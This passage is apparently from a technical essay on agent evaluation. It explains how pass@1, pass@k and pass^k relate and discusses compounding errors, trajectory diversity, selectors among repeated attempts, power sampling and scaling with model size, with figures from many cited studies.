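| 90% | 12% | 48% | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 52% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 0.4% | 5% |

The two agents differ by only 20 percentage points per step, but with 64 attempts, the agent at 90% per step appears able to do the task and the agent at 70% appears unable to. The agent at 70% would need about 870 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

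Suppose the weaker agent could check each step perfectly, undo it if it was wrong, and attempt it up to three times. Each step would then succeed with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and the whole task with probability 58%, compared with 0.08% without the check. An agent that fails to recognise its mistakes can therefore appear unable to do the work.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same model to calculate how long a task can be before success falls to 50%:

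- number of steps = ln(0.5) / ln(r)

If steps succeed independently, a model has about a 50% chance of completing 2 steps without error at 70% accuracy per step, 7 at 90% and 69 at 99%. One experiment used a task that required almost no planning or outside knowledge. Models received a table of words and numbers, and each turn they had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Most were nearly perfect on the first turn. When they had to answer without intermediate reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Failing the long task did not mean that a model lacked the knowledge needed for any of its steps.

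### When steps are not independent

Real agents often don't fit this independent-error model. In Wan and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of subtasks when each was tested separately. If its errors were independent, it would pass about 35% of twenty-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the difference arises because the grader did not require agents to repeat every intermediate subtask. A model that handled the early subtasks in a chain also tended to handle the later ones.

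Failures were unevenly spread over the steps. Wan and colleagues set aside the tasks that no model passed and other tasks from the same two groups. In 77% of the remaining failed runs on the longest chains, the model had done the required work and failed only on the final answer. Nearly all of these runs came from two task settings.

How uneven reliability affects the gap depends on whether it varies between tasks or between attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent must get 20 steps right, and its chance of success on each step is 100% in half of cases and 80% in the other half. If the halves are different tasks, pass@1 is 51% and pass@64 is 76%. If they are different attempts at the same task, pass@1 is still 51%, but pass@64 is nearly 100%. The average chance per step is 90% either way, so the gap can't be predicted from that average alone.

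Agents can also recover from errors, but often don't. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from 18.74% of its erroneous steps on multi-turn tool tasks and corrected every error in only 14.19% of the runs that contained any. Rahman and colleagues found that recovery depends on the feedback an environment provides. Software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered when tests or error messages exposed them. Computer-use agents more often noticed the error but failed to recover.

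Errors can also cause more errors. In Rahman and colleagues' data, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Sinha and colleagues tested this directly by inserting errors into a model's history, and its later accuracy fell. Recent models that reason before answering did not show this effect.

Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need for the task. He withdrew that hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton found declining failure rates for every model tested. If an agent completes a task half the time, the constant rate predicts 6% success on a task four times as long, while the typical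 declining rate predicts about 20%.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports the opposite trend within long runs, with average step accuracy falling from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Both findings could be true, because Ord's rate measures failures only among runs that have not yet failed, whereas average step accuracy also includes steps taken after an earlier error. A run that has gone wrong may keep producing errors even as the remaining runs become less likely to fail.

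*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent compounding as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law, and we should do the same here. The table's exact percentages will often be wrong, but small differences in step reliability can still produce large differences in task success when many steps must go right and the agent rarely corrects itself.

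### Reading the three figures together

Computing pass@1, pass@k and pass^k from the same attempts narrows the possible explanations for a large gap. The labels in the table are approximate and depend on k. Each example lists pass@1, pass@k and pass^k in that order unless noted.

| pass@1, pass@k, pass^k | Example | What we can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, high | The most consistent model tested by Wan and colleagues, with a pass^5 of 86.1% | The agent solves most tasks nearly every time | Whether the remaining tasks are too hard or faulty |
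| Fairly high, high, much lower | GPT-5.4-mini in the same tests: 68.5%, at least 85.4%, 42.2% (k = 5) | A few attempts are enough for most tasks, but many results are unreliable | Whether one weak step or many small errors cause the failures |
| Middling, high, low | Kimi-K3 on Li and colleagues' tasks: 57.4%, 93.9%, 17.6% (k = 20) | The agent solves most tasks on some attempts but not all | Whether it knows how to succeed or guesses at a key step, and whether a selector could find the good runs |
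| Low, middling, lower but above zero | DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, tested by Bjarnason and colleagues: 34.4%, 52.9%, 15.5% (k = 5) | Some tasks are reliable, some occasional and some unsolved | How many of the unsolved tasks would yield to more attempts |
| All three low and nearly equal | The all-or-nothing agent: 30%, 30%, 30% (any k) | Within k attempts, the agent solves each task either every time or never | Whether it lacks the ability, or its attempts are too alike, or the scaffold or step limit holds it back |
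| Very low, high only at large k, near zero | The agent at 80% per step: 1.2%, 52%, 0% (k = 64) | Successes are possible but rare | Whether they reflect fragile skill, lucky guesses or grading errors |
| Near zero, low, near zero | The agent at 70% per step: 0.08%, 5%, 0% (k = 64) | The agent is of little use on these tasks, even with k attempts | Whether some step is beyond it, or modest errors compound |

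## Tests that separate missing capacity from unused diversity

Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k depend only on p, the agent's chance of success in one attempt, so they don't explain why p is low. An evaluator can investigate by examining the trajectories, or by changing how the agent samples or how someone picks among its attempts. The table lists five such tests. In the last two, a good result shows that the agent has an ability it wasn't using, but a bad result may only mean that the sampling method or the selector was poor.

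| Test | Points to unused diversity | Points to missing capacity, or is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how much the attempts differ | The agent takes several routes and some succeed | It fails along many routes (missing capacity), or repeats one failing route (unclear) |
| Compare successes and failures on the same task | The successes share a method that the failures abandon | They differ only in a guess |
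| Continue from the middle of a successful run | The success rate jumps after one step that the agent sometimes gets right | The success rate stays low from almost every starting point |
| Change the sampling and leave the model alone | Pass@1 rises | Pass@1 does not rise (unclear) |
| Let a selector pick one attempt | Accuracy comes close to pass@k | Accuracy stays near pass@1 (unclear) |

### Why pass@k does not measure diversity

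Suppose two agents each solve a task in half of their attempts, one always by the same route and the other by ten different routes. Both have a pass@5 of 97%, because the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k depends only on the success rate p and the number of attempts k. Even so, researchers often treat a high pass@k at large k as a sign that training has not narrowed the range of a model's solutions.

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on grade-school mathematics in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small open-weight model, on 1,500 problems in two ways. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, sampled eight answers per problem and reinforced the better-scoring ones. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also sampled eight answers, but trained the model to reproduce only the shortest correct one. They ran each method three times with different random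 seeds.

The researchers then drew 32 answers to each of 100 new problems and measured diversity in three ways. The first, token entropy, is the model's average uncertainty about the next token. The second, answer entropy, is high when a model spreads its final answers evenly over many values and zero when it always gives the same one. The third is the number of different final answers per problem.

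| | Fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy | +0.028 | −0.055 |
| Change in answer entropy | +0.091 | −0.164 |
| Change in different answers per problem | +0.56 | −1.30 |
| pass@1 after training | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| pass@8 after training | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| pass@32 after training | 97.2% | 96.9% |

All three diversity measures rose in every fine-tuning run and fell in every GRPO run. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model barely changed the fine-tuning results. Even though diversity moved in opposite directions, pass@8 and pass@32 did not clearly differ between the methods. Pass@1 did differ, but it was higher for the model with less diverse solutions.

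Some of the difference in diversity arises because each problem has one right answer, so a more accurate model will usually give fewer different answers. Rath and colleagues therefore measured diversity among correct solutions alone, dividing the number of different three-word sequences by the total number. This ratio was 15% lower after GRPO than after fine-tuning, and 14% lower when they cut all solutions to the same length. Among wrong answers alone, with equal numbers per problem, the difference was 2% to 3%. These checks used two of the three seeds because a logging error had overwritten the data for the third.

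Since pass@32 was close to 100%, the two methods may have looked alike only because neither had room to improve. The researchers checked this on 100 hard competition problems, where pass@16 stayed below 67%. GRPO led at k = 1 and k = 2, but the methods were again statistically indistinguishable from k = 4 onward. These results don't prove the methods were equal. On the grade-school problems, for example, the experiment could have missed a true difference of two or three points at k = 8 or k = 32.

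Evaluators should always test the starting model too, because a comparison of two trained models can't show whether either one improved. On the grade-school problems, GRPO raised pass@1 by about 5 points, while fine-tuning lowered it by one or two. On the hard problems, the starting model scored higher than every trained version at every k. The fine-tuned models were 3 to 3.5 points below it for k up to 4. GRPO's shortfall grew from 0.7 points at k = 1 to 3.7 at k = 16, which was within the noise. GRPO therefore beat fine-tuning on the hard problems because its scores fell less, not because it gained new ability.

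The experiment covered one small model that gave single answers. Its training results may not carry over to larger models or to agents, but the argument about the formula applies to both.

### Diversity measures for agents

Two agent trajectories can be worded differently throughout and still follow the same plan, so token entropy is a poor guide to what an agent does. Reducing each trajectory to its sequence of actions is better. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) distinguishes trajectory entropy, the variety of complete paths, from tool entropy, how evenly an agent uses its tools.

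For example, suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task:

- six follow search → read → answer
- three follow search → code → test → answer
- one follows search → search → answer

The attempts follow three distinct sequences. Trajectory entropy is the sum of −q × log q over these sequences, where q is the share of attempts that follow each one. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.90. Raising e to that power gives 2.5, so the attempts are about as varied as if they were split equally among 2.5 sequences.

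Counting distinct sequences works badly for long tasks because almost every thirty-step sequence is unique, even if two runs differ only in one extra file read. Edit distance avoids this problem by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Turning search → read → answer into search → code → test → answer takes one substitution and one insertion. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives 2/4, or 0.5. This normalized distance averages 0.28 over all 45 pairs of attempts in the example.

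Plain edit distance counts every substitution equally, although replacing one search tool with another matters less than replacing a search with a refund. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) weights each substitution by the types of the two tools, and uses the resulting distance to group airline customer-service trajectories from different tasks. The groups matched distinct customer requests, such as demanding a refund or booking and then updating a flight, whereas trajectories grouped by plain edit distance were often only superficially similar. The same weighting should help in comparing repeated attempts at one task.

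An evaluator can also choose which differences between trajectories to measure. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, describe each trajectory by a few numbers, such as how often the agent took each type of action or visited each location, and then measure how far apart the successful trajectories are. For a search agent, an evaluator could compare the queries it sends, since training can change how varied they are.

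Their experiments with agents gave a result similar to the one from grade-school mathematics. They trained a small model to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, with and without a reward for diversity. One version trained with the reward had the same success rate as the ordinary agent, 91.6%, but more than twice its action-diversity score. On one task, putting a spray bottle in a cabinet, the ordinary agent and a version rewarded for visiting different locations both succeeded in all eight attempts, so pass@k was 100% for both, regardless of how varied their routes were.

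That variety helped when conditions changed. On tasks with known alternative solutions, training for diversity raised success by 8.3 points when the user restricted which locations the agent could use, and by 7.5 points when something in the environment stopped working. Some versions of the training also had drawbacks, and one version succeeded only 86.8% of the time on the ordinary tasks. Penalizing the ordinary agent for repeating words did not make its actions more varied.

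High diversity can be a bad sign. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, which covers 1,140 runs of six models, agents were right 90.2% of the time where they used similar tool sequences across runs and 61.2% where they did not. Differences in the inputs they gave the tools had no clear relation to success. An agent that can't solve a task may try something different in every run, so it makes sense to measure diversity separately for successes and failures, using the same number of runs from each agent.

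When an agent never solves a task, the diversity of its failures helps decide what to test next. If twenty attempts all edit the same wrong file, the success probability p is low under the current sampling settings, but the attempts tell us little about whether the agent could fix the right file. If the attempts try many reasonable approaches and all fail, missing capacity is more likely, provided that the task is sound and the agent had enough steps.

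### Comparing successes and failures on the same task

When an agent succeeds in some runs of a task and fails in others, the evaluator can look for what differs between them. Lee did this on the Toolathlon benchmark for the 515 model-task pairs (22.5%) that had mixed results across three runs.

For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A run's adherence to this list is

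- adherence = tools in both the run and the list / tools in either one

If the list contains three tools and a run uses two of them plus one other, the run's adherence is 2/4, or 0.5. On average, adherence was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed runs by the same model on the same task (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). This difference is modest, and in about 40% of the mixed pairs the successes were no closer to the list than the failures. In a regression, an increase of 0.060 was associated with a 5.3-point higher chance of success.

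The difference appeared late in the runs. It was about zero a tenth of the way through, 0.012 at the halfway point, 0.015 at three-quarters and 0.039 at the end, in a slightly smaller set of pairs. Only the last two figures were statistically significant. After a call to a tool that was not on the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list too. Lee concludes that agents gradually drift away from a working method, and that a single early mistake doesn't usually decide the result.

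The paper also estimates that if a monitor restarted the third of runs with the lowest adherence at the three-quarter mark, their success rate would rise 8.8 points, from 44.9% to 53.7%. This estimate comes from the regression, not from restarting any runs. It assumes that each restarted run would reach the adherence of a successful run, which Lee calls conservative. I expect a smaller gain, because a restarted run can fail too.

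In the 515 mixed pairs, 763 of 1,545 runs (49%) succeeded. If restarted runs succeeded at that rate, the gain would be about 4.5 points, roughly half the estimate.

Such a monitor would also be hard to build. It needs a list of tools from successful runs on the same task, which doesn't exist for a new task, and a way to detect when a run is three-quarters complete. The estimate covers only pairs with mixed results, but a monitor in real use would also restart runs on tasks that the model always fails.

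A more basic objection is that tool use may be a result of progress as well as a cause of it. In the paper's example, the task is to create a project milestone on GitHub, and the list has three tools, which fetch data, write a file and declare the task done. The successful run took six steps. The failed run made the same first five choices, then fetched a web page instead of writing the file, and made 32 more calls to tools not on the list without writing it. Its adherence is low partly because it never reached the final stage. If failed runs often get stuck before the last tools on the list, a difference in adherence will appear late even when its cause came much earlier. In this example, the wrong turn came at step six of about 38, so it looks more like one early mistake than gradual drift.

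Three runs per pair are also too few to show how often each model would succeed. Some other difference between runs could affect both tool use and success, and Lee acknowledges this problem and proposes an experiment to address it. The study gives good evidence that tool use and success are correlated within a task, but much weaker evidence that keeping an agent to the usual tools would make it succeed.

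The late difference is compatible with the coding runs of Bjarnason and colleagues, which typically diverged in wording within the first few percent of the trajectory. Lee's measure treats two calls to the same search tool as identical even if their queries differ, and early differences in wording may not affect the choice of tools until much later.

### Continuing from the middle of a successful run

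An evaluator can restore the environment to several points partway through a successful run and let the agent continue many times from each. Comparing the success rates shows where in the run the chance of success changes.

Suppose an agent solves a task in 2% of full attempts. It succeeds 3% of the time when started after the ninth step of a successful run, and 60% when started after the tenth. The tenth step is then the main obstacle, and the agent gets past it about 5% of the time (3% divided by 60%). The evaluator can sample that step hundreds of times, which takes much less compute than hundreds of full runs, and read the agent's reasons for its correct choices. If the reasons are sound, the agent has an ability that it rarely uses, but if it is picking one of twenty customer records at random, it lacks information.

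*Before They Can Solve* (2026) uses a related method to predict how well base models will perform as coding agents after further training. It replays a successful run by a strong model and finds the decisive step, the first point where the accumulated code changes pass the tests. One of its measures is pass@k for attempts that start with part of that run already done. Another is how well the base model predicts the recorded actions. Across ten models, this second measure had a rank correlation with later SWE-bench Verified scores of 0.915 when averaged over all steps and 0.964 when computed only at the decisive step. This suggests that a model's predictions at a few steps contain much of the information about what it will be able to do after training.

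However, the decisive step may not be the hardest one. An agent often has to find the fault before it can write the fix, and the difficult search may be over by the time the tests pass. A run by a stronger model can also reveal part of the solution, so the agent's own successful runs are a better starting point if it has any.

### Changing the sampling but not the model

If a different way of sampling raises pass@1 without any training or new information, the model must already have had the ability. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling, which favors complete texts that the model considers likely. If P(x) is the probability that the model gives to a whole text x, power sampling aims to draw x with a probability proportional to

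- P(x)^α

where α is greater than 1. The researchers used α = 4.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token without accounting for the text that follows. Suppose a model can begin in two ways. Beginning A leads to a single text with probability 0.4, and beginning B leads to two texts with probability 0.3 each. Ordinary sampling chooses A 40% of the time. A temperature of 0.25, which is equivalent to α = 4 for single tokens, gives A a weight of 0.4^4 and B a weight of 0.6^4, so A is chosen only 16% of the time. Power sampling with α = 4 gives A the same weight but B a weight of 0.3^4 + 0.3^4, so A is chosen 61% of the time. It favors A because A leads to the most likely complete text.

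Calculating P(x)^α for every possible text would take far too long, so Karan and Du approximate it with a standard statistical method called Metropolis–Hastings. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and keeps the new version with probability

- min(1, [P(new)^α × Q(old)] / [P(old)^α × Q(new)])

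Q(new) is the chance of proposing the new version from the old one, and Q(old) is the chance of proposing the old version from the new one. After ten such rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats. The program never checks whether an answer is right.

The table compares the results with GRPO training on competition mathematics. All figures are success rates with one final answer.

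| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, short programs | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science questions | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, short programs | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

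On mathematics, power sampling gave the Qwen model most of the gain that reinforcement learning did, and on programs it gave slightly more. This is strong evidence that, before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve many of the problems it failed on one try. The pass@k results on mathematics fit this explanation. Power sampling beat ordinary sampling at small k and the two converged at large k, as expected if power sampling made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. The curve for the GRPO model flattened earlier.

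Low temperature alone produced 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained on mathematics for the Qwen model, so much of the improvement came from replacing a poor sampling setting. Power sampling's largest advantage over GRPO, 59.8 points for Phi-3.5-mini on programming, is also misleading, because GRPO training on mathematics had made that model worse at programming.

These tests covered single answers to questions in mathematics, programming and science. Applying the method to agents would be difficult. Rewriting a trajectory from the middle means returning the environment to that point, which is impossible if the agent has already sent an email. The token overhead also grows with length. Power sampling generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for mathematics answers that averaged 679 tokens. With the same formula and settings, it would generate about 260 times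 as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an agent run of 20,000 tokens.

A negative result from power sampling would not prove missing capacity, because power sampling helps only when right solutions are more likely, as complete texts, than wrong ones. If a wrong solution is more likely, power sampling makes the right one rarer.

A simpler experiment is to retry the tasks an agent never solved, using a different temperature or a different instruction about how to begin. The evaluator should also make the same number of extra attempts with the old settings, since more attempts alone will solve some tasks. The new instructions must not contain hints about the solution. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) found that making an agent's attempts more diverse improved its performance.

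### Picking one attempt without the grader

The most practical test is to try to use the diversity. The agent makes k attempts, a selector picks one, and the grader then marks only that attempt. Picking at random gives pass@1 on average, and a perfect selector gives pass@k. The share of the gap that a selector captures is therefore

- share captured = (selected accuracy − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1)

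*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) shows that the accuracy of a selected answer can level off as the number of samples grows. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote up to 500 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified, along with tests meant to reproduce the reported bug. A program then used those tests to choose one patch. Accuracy rose from 33.6% with 20 patches to 40.0% with 160, but only to 41.0% with 500. The system followed a fixed sequence of stages instead of choosing its own actions as an agent would.

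This plateau may have occurred because the extra patches contained few new solutions, or because the tests failed to pick them out. Wei and colleagues do not report a matching pass@k curve, so we can't tell which from the plateau alone. But they found that using more tests on the same 500 patches raised accuracy from 38.8% to 41.0%, so selection with fewer tests had missed at least some correct patches.

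Two agent studies report both figures. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, ran agents on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and also tried a method that shortens the agent's context as it works. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested agents on search, coding, reasoning and tool use, with the tools for all domains available at once. In that study's rows, the agent's own model compared two runs at a time and kept the one it judged better.

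| Agent and tasks | k | pass@1 | Selected | pass@k | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, command line | 3 | 59.2% | 64.0% | 70.8% | 41% |
| Kimi K2.6 with shortened context, command line | 3 | 61.4% | 69.7% | 74.2% | 65% |
| GLM 5.1, command line | 3 | 49.8% | 55.1% | 65.2% | 34% |
| GPT-5.5, command line | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B, coding | 4 | 22.5% | 29.7% | 40.0% | 41% |
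| DeepSeek-R1, coding | 4 | 10.8% | 23.4% | 26.2% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1, search | 4 | 20.1% | 22.1% | 29.7% | 21% |

The GPT-5.5 figures come from an earlier study that Nguyen and colleagues cite, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the attempts. The shares are rough because each benchmark has at most a couple of hundred tasks, so a few different choices would change them noticeably.

Li, Ming and colleagues emphasize the remaining difference between selected accuracy and pass@k, which they call the verification gap. It persisted when they raised k to 16 for two of the models. At k = 4, however, comparing pairs of runs closed at least half of the gap in eight of ten combinations of model and domain in search and coding.

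Two other scores in that study don't show that models choose among their own runs better than GPT-5 does. For "self-choice", the model judged each run separately, and the score covers only runs that the grader had already accepted. A model that approved every run would get a perfect score, so the score doesn't measure selection. The study also used GPT-5 as an outside judge, and its score was below pass@1 even at k = 1, when there was only one run to choose. The judge could lose points by rejecting a correct run, whereas a selector must return a run.

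Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, often helps less. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports gains of 0 to 2 points for multi-step agents. Voting helps on tasks the agent usually gets right and can lower accuracy on the rest. If all wrong attempts give the same answer, a vote among five independent attempts is right 84% of the time when each attempt has a 70% chance of being right. When that chance falls to 30%, the vote is right only 16% of the time, although pass@5 is 83%.

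The same paper found disagreement between runs more useful as a warning. When the researchers ranked questions by how much the runs disagreed, a failed question ranked above a successful one 65% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking by the model's stated confidence gave 48% to 55%. Disagreement may therefore signal that an agent is likely to be wrong even when voting can't find the right answer.

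### Why a selector's failure does not prove missing capacity

A selector's score depends on both the selector and the attempts it chooses from. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) separates the two by keeping the pool of candidate solutions fixed and comparing the selector's verdict on each candidate with the official verdict. An evaluator can do the same with agents by saving all k trajectories and running several selectors on them. If one selector captures 20% of the gap and another captures 60%, the difference comes from the selectors, because both chose from the same attempts.

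*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) contrasts selectors that choose among finished runs with selectors that compare possible actions before each step. If every run went wrong somewhere, choosing among finished runs can't help, but choosing at each step can combine good decisions that never occurred together in one run. The agent's accuracy can therefore exceed the pass@k of ordinary attempts. However, generating and scoring alternatives throughout the run takes extra compute. *SWE-VERIFIER* uses less by scoring the agent's first proposal and generating alternatives only when they seem necessary.

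If a much stronger model selects the right run, it may have solved the task itself and recognized the matching answer. In that case, its success shows that the two models work well together, but not that the weaker one could tell right from wrong. The selector that Nguyen and colleagues built for Kimi and GLM avoids this problem because it could not do any of the tasks itself. It is a small statistical classifier, trained on runs by the other model, that uses features such as the number of steps, the length of the solution and how many lines the solution shares with the other attempts. The correct runs therefore differed from the failed ones in ways that even a simple program could detect.

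When every selector fails, an expert can read a sample of the trajectories without seeing the grades. If the expert can pick out the successes from the agent's reasoning and test results, the trajectories contained enough information and the selectors failed to use it. If the expert can't, and the successful runs give no better reasons for their key choices than the failed ones, the agent probably guessed. More attempts would then raise pass@k, but identifying the right answer would require the grader or new evidence.

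## How the gap changes with model size

The gap between pass@1 and pass@k first grows and then shrinks as an agent improves, so a larger model can have a bigger or smaller gap than a smaller one. A fair comparison of sizes therefore needs to use models with similar pass@1, or to measure the share of first-attempt failures that further attempts recover instead of the raw gap.

Results from two small reasoning models show how misleading the raw gap can be. *Funnel of Thoughts* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) recorded 32 answers per problem from the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. AIME is a mathematics contest with 30 problems a year.

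| Model and test | pass@1 | pass@32 | Gap | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.2% | 80.0% | 50.8 points | 72% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 54.9% | 83.3% | 28.4 points | 63% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 24.3% | 53.3% | 29.1 points | 38% |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 39.1% | 66.7% | 27.6 points | 45% |
| 1.5B, programming | 15.1% | 35.4% | 20.3 points | 24% |
| 7B, programming | 36.6% | 61.6% | 25.0 points | 39% |

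Increasing model size from 1.5B to 7B parameters nearly halved the gap on one contest, hardly changed it on another and widened it on the programming test. The share recovered rose on two of the tests and fell on AIME 2024, where the smaller model solved 24 problems at least once and the larger one solved 25. These results come from single answers rather than agent runs, but the gap is calculated the same way for both.

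### Size as a saving in attempts

Much of the thinking about model size and repeated sampling goes back to *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). In one of its five evaluations, an agent using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 independent attempts at each software repair task in SWE-bench Lite. It solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. For 11.3% of the tasks, the tests could both pass and fail the same patch on different runs, which favors an agent that tries 250 times, but leaving those tasks out gave similar results.

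At 2024 prices, five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the tasks for $10.80 in total. A single attempt per task in the same scaffold solved fewer tasks and cost more, at 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The comparison of model sizes used up to 10,000 single-answer samples per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. If each sample had had a 0.02% chance of success on every problem, 10,000 samples would have solved 86% of them, so the model's rare successes must have come from a small group of problems. The eight Pythia models (70 million to 12 billion parameters) solved no CodeContests problems at any number of samples.

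On a graph of pass@k against the logarithm of k, models from the same family traced S-shaped curves with about the same slope but different horizontal positions. When Brown and colleagues slid the curves sideways until they met at k = 1, the curves nearly coincided. Sliding a curve along a logarithmic axis amounts to multiplying the number of attempts, so

- pass@k of the larger model ≈ pass@(s × k) of the smaller model

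where s is the same for every k. If the smaller model needs 10 attempts to match one by the larger model, it needs 100 to match ten.

The shift would be exact if, on every task, one attempt by the larger model were as likely to succeed as s attempts by the smaller one. With s = 10, a task with p = 1% for the smaller model would have p = 9.6% for the larger one, and a task at 10% would move to 65%. A task at zero would stay at zero. Increasing model size would then make existing successes more frequent without adding new ones, as the unused-diversity explanation would predict. But the curves average over tasks, so they could also coincide after the shift if the two models solve quite different problems.

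The value of s depends on the kind of task. Brown and colleagues compared Llama-3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters using equal compute. The 8B model always solved more problems on three mathematics benchmarks, but the 70B model almost always solved more on CodeContests. An attempt by the 70B model uses roughly nine times as much compute, so it was worth fewer than about nine 8B attempts in mathematics and usually more in programming.

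This exchange also requires a grader that can identify the correct answers. On competition mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, choosing answers by majority vote or with a scoring model improved accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

### Where Pythia breaks the pattern

Pythia's largest model has about 170 times as many parameters as its smallest, but every Pythia model failed all 10,000 attempts at each CodeContests problem. These failures don't prove that a model's success rate on a problem is zero, but they put it below about 0.03%, too low for more attempts to be a practical remedy. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. That seems likely, since Gemma-2B solved some of the problems with about a sixth of the parameters of the largest Pythia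 model.

On competition mathematics, Pythia appears to follow the pattern. The pass rate of its 160-million-parameter model rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. However, every Pythia model did worse on such problems than the guesser built by Yona and colleagues, so Pythia's curve may mainly show how quickly a model's samples cover the common answers.

A model can reason validly even on problems it rarely solves. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to grade-school problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%. Of the 15 solutions to problems that the model got right at most a tenth of the time, 11 had valid reasoning, one did not, and three were for a problem with a wrong answer key. Yona and colleagues found that most of the correct answers they checked from the larger Pythia-12B rested on wrong reasoning, though the problems were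 harder. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to whether its occasional successes come from skill or luck.

### A law for training compute and attempts

A later study tested whether extra training does more than shift the curve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and proposed a formula for pass@k. With Q for pass@k and C for the computation used in training, it is

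- log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

The constants A, α, β and δ depend on the benchmark. For a fixed C, plotting log(−log Q) against log k gives a straight line that slopes downward, because more attempts bring pass@k closer to 100%.

The last term is the interaction between training and attempts. Without it, the lines for different amounts of training would be parallel, and multiplying C by a fixed factor would have the same effect as multiplying k by a fixed factor, which is the sideways shift. With it, the slope is β + δ log C, so it depends on training. Krajewski and colleagues found that the lines became steeper as C increased, meaning that each extra attempt did proportionally more for models with more training.

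For example, suppose a small model has a pass@1 of 10%, and ten attempts cut its −log Q in half, giving a pass@10 of 32%. A larger model with a pass@1 of 40% and the same slope would reach 63%. If ten attempts instead reduced the larger model's −log Q to 32% of its starting value, its pass@10 would be 75%, so the steeper slope would add 12 points to the gap.

If the steeper slope continued to large k, the theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues would also imply that fewer tasks have a p close to zero. Extra training would then have left fewer nearly impossible tasks, which is more than a uniform reduction in the attempts needed.

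The evidence for the law comes from code generation, and nobody has shown that it holds for agents. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to HumanEval's short Python problems, using k up to 32 and training budgets below 6 × 10²¹ operations. The average error was 1.1 percentage points on the data used for fitting and 2.8 on results beyond those limits. Like the theorem, the law assumes that no task is impossible, so it can't be used to identify impossible tasks. It also doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of training data, because their standard recipe uses 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model twice as large is also trained on twice as much text.

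### Four sizes of one agent

The closest thing to a controlled size comparison for agents is a small experiment in *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026). Each of four Qwen3.5 models used the same scaffold to write a program that packs irregular shapes together, with five trials of up to 50 million tokens each. The agent could submit improved programs throughout a trial, and each submission received a numerical score instead of a pass or fail.

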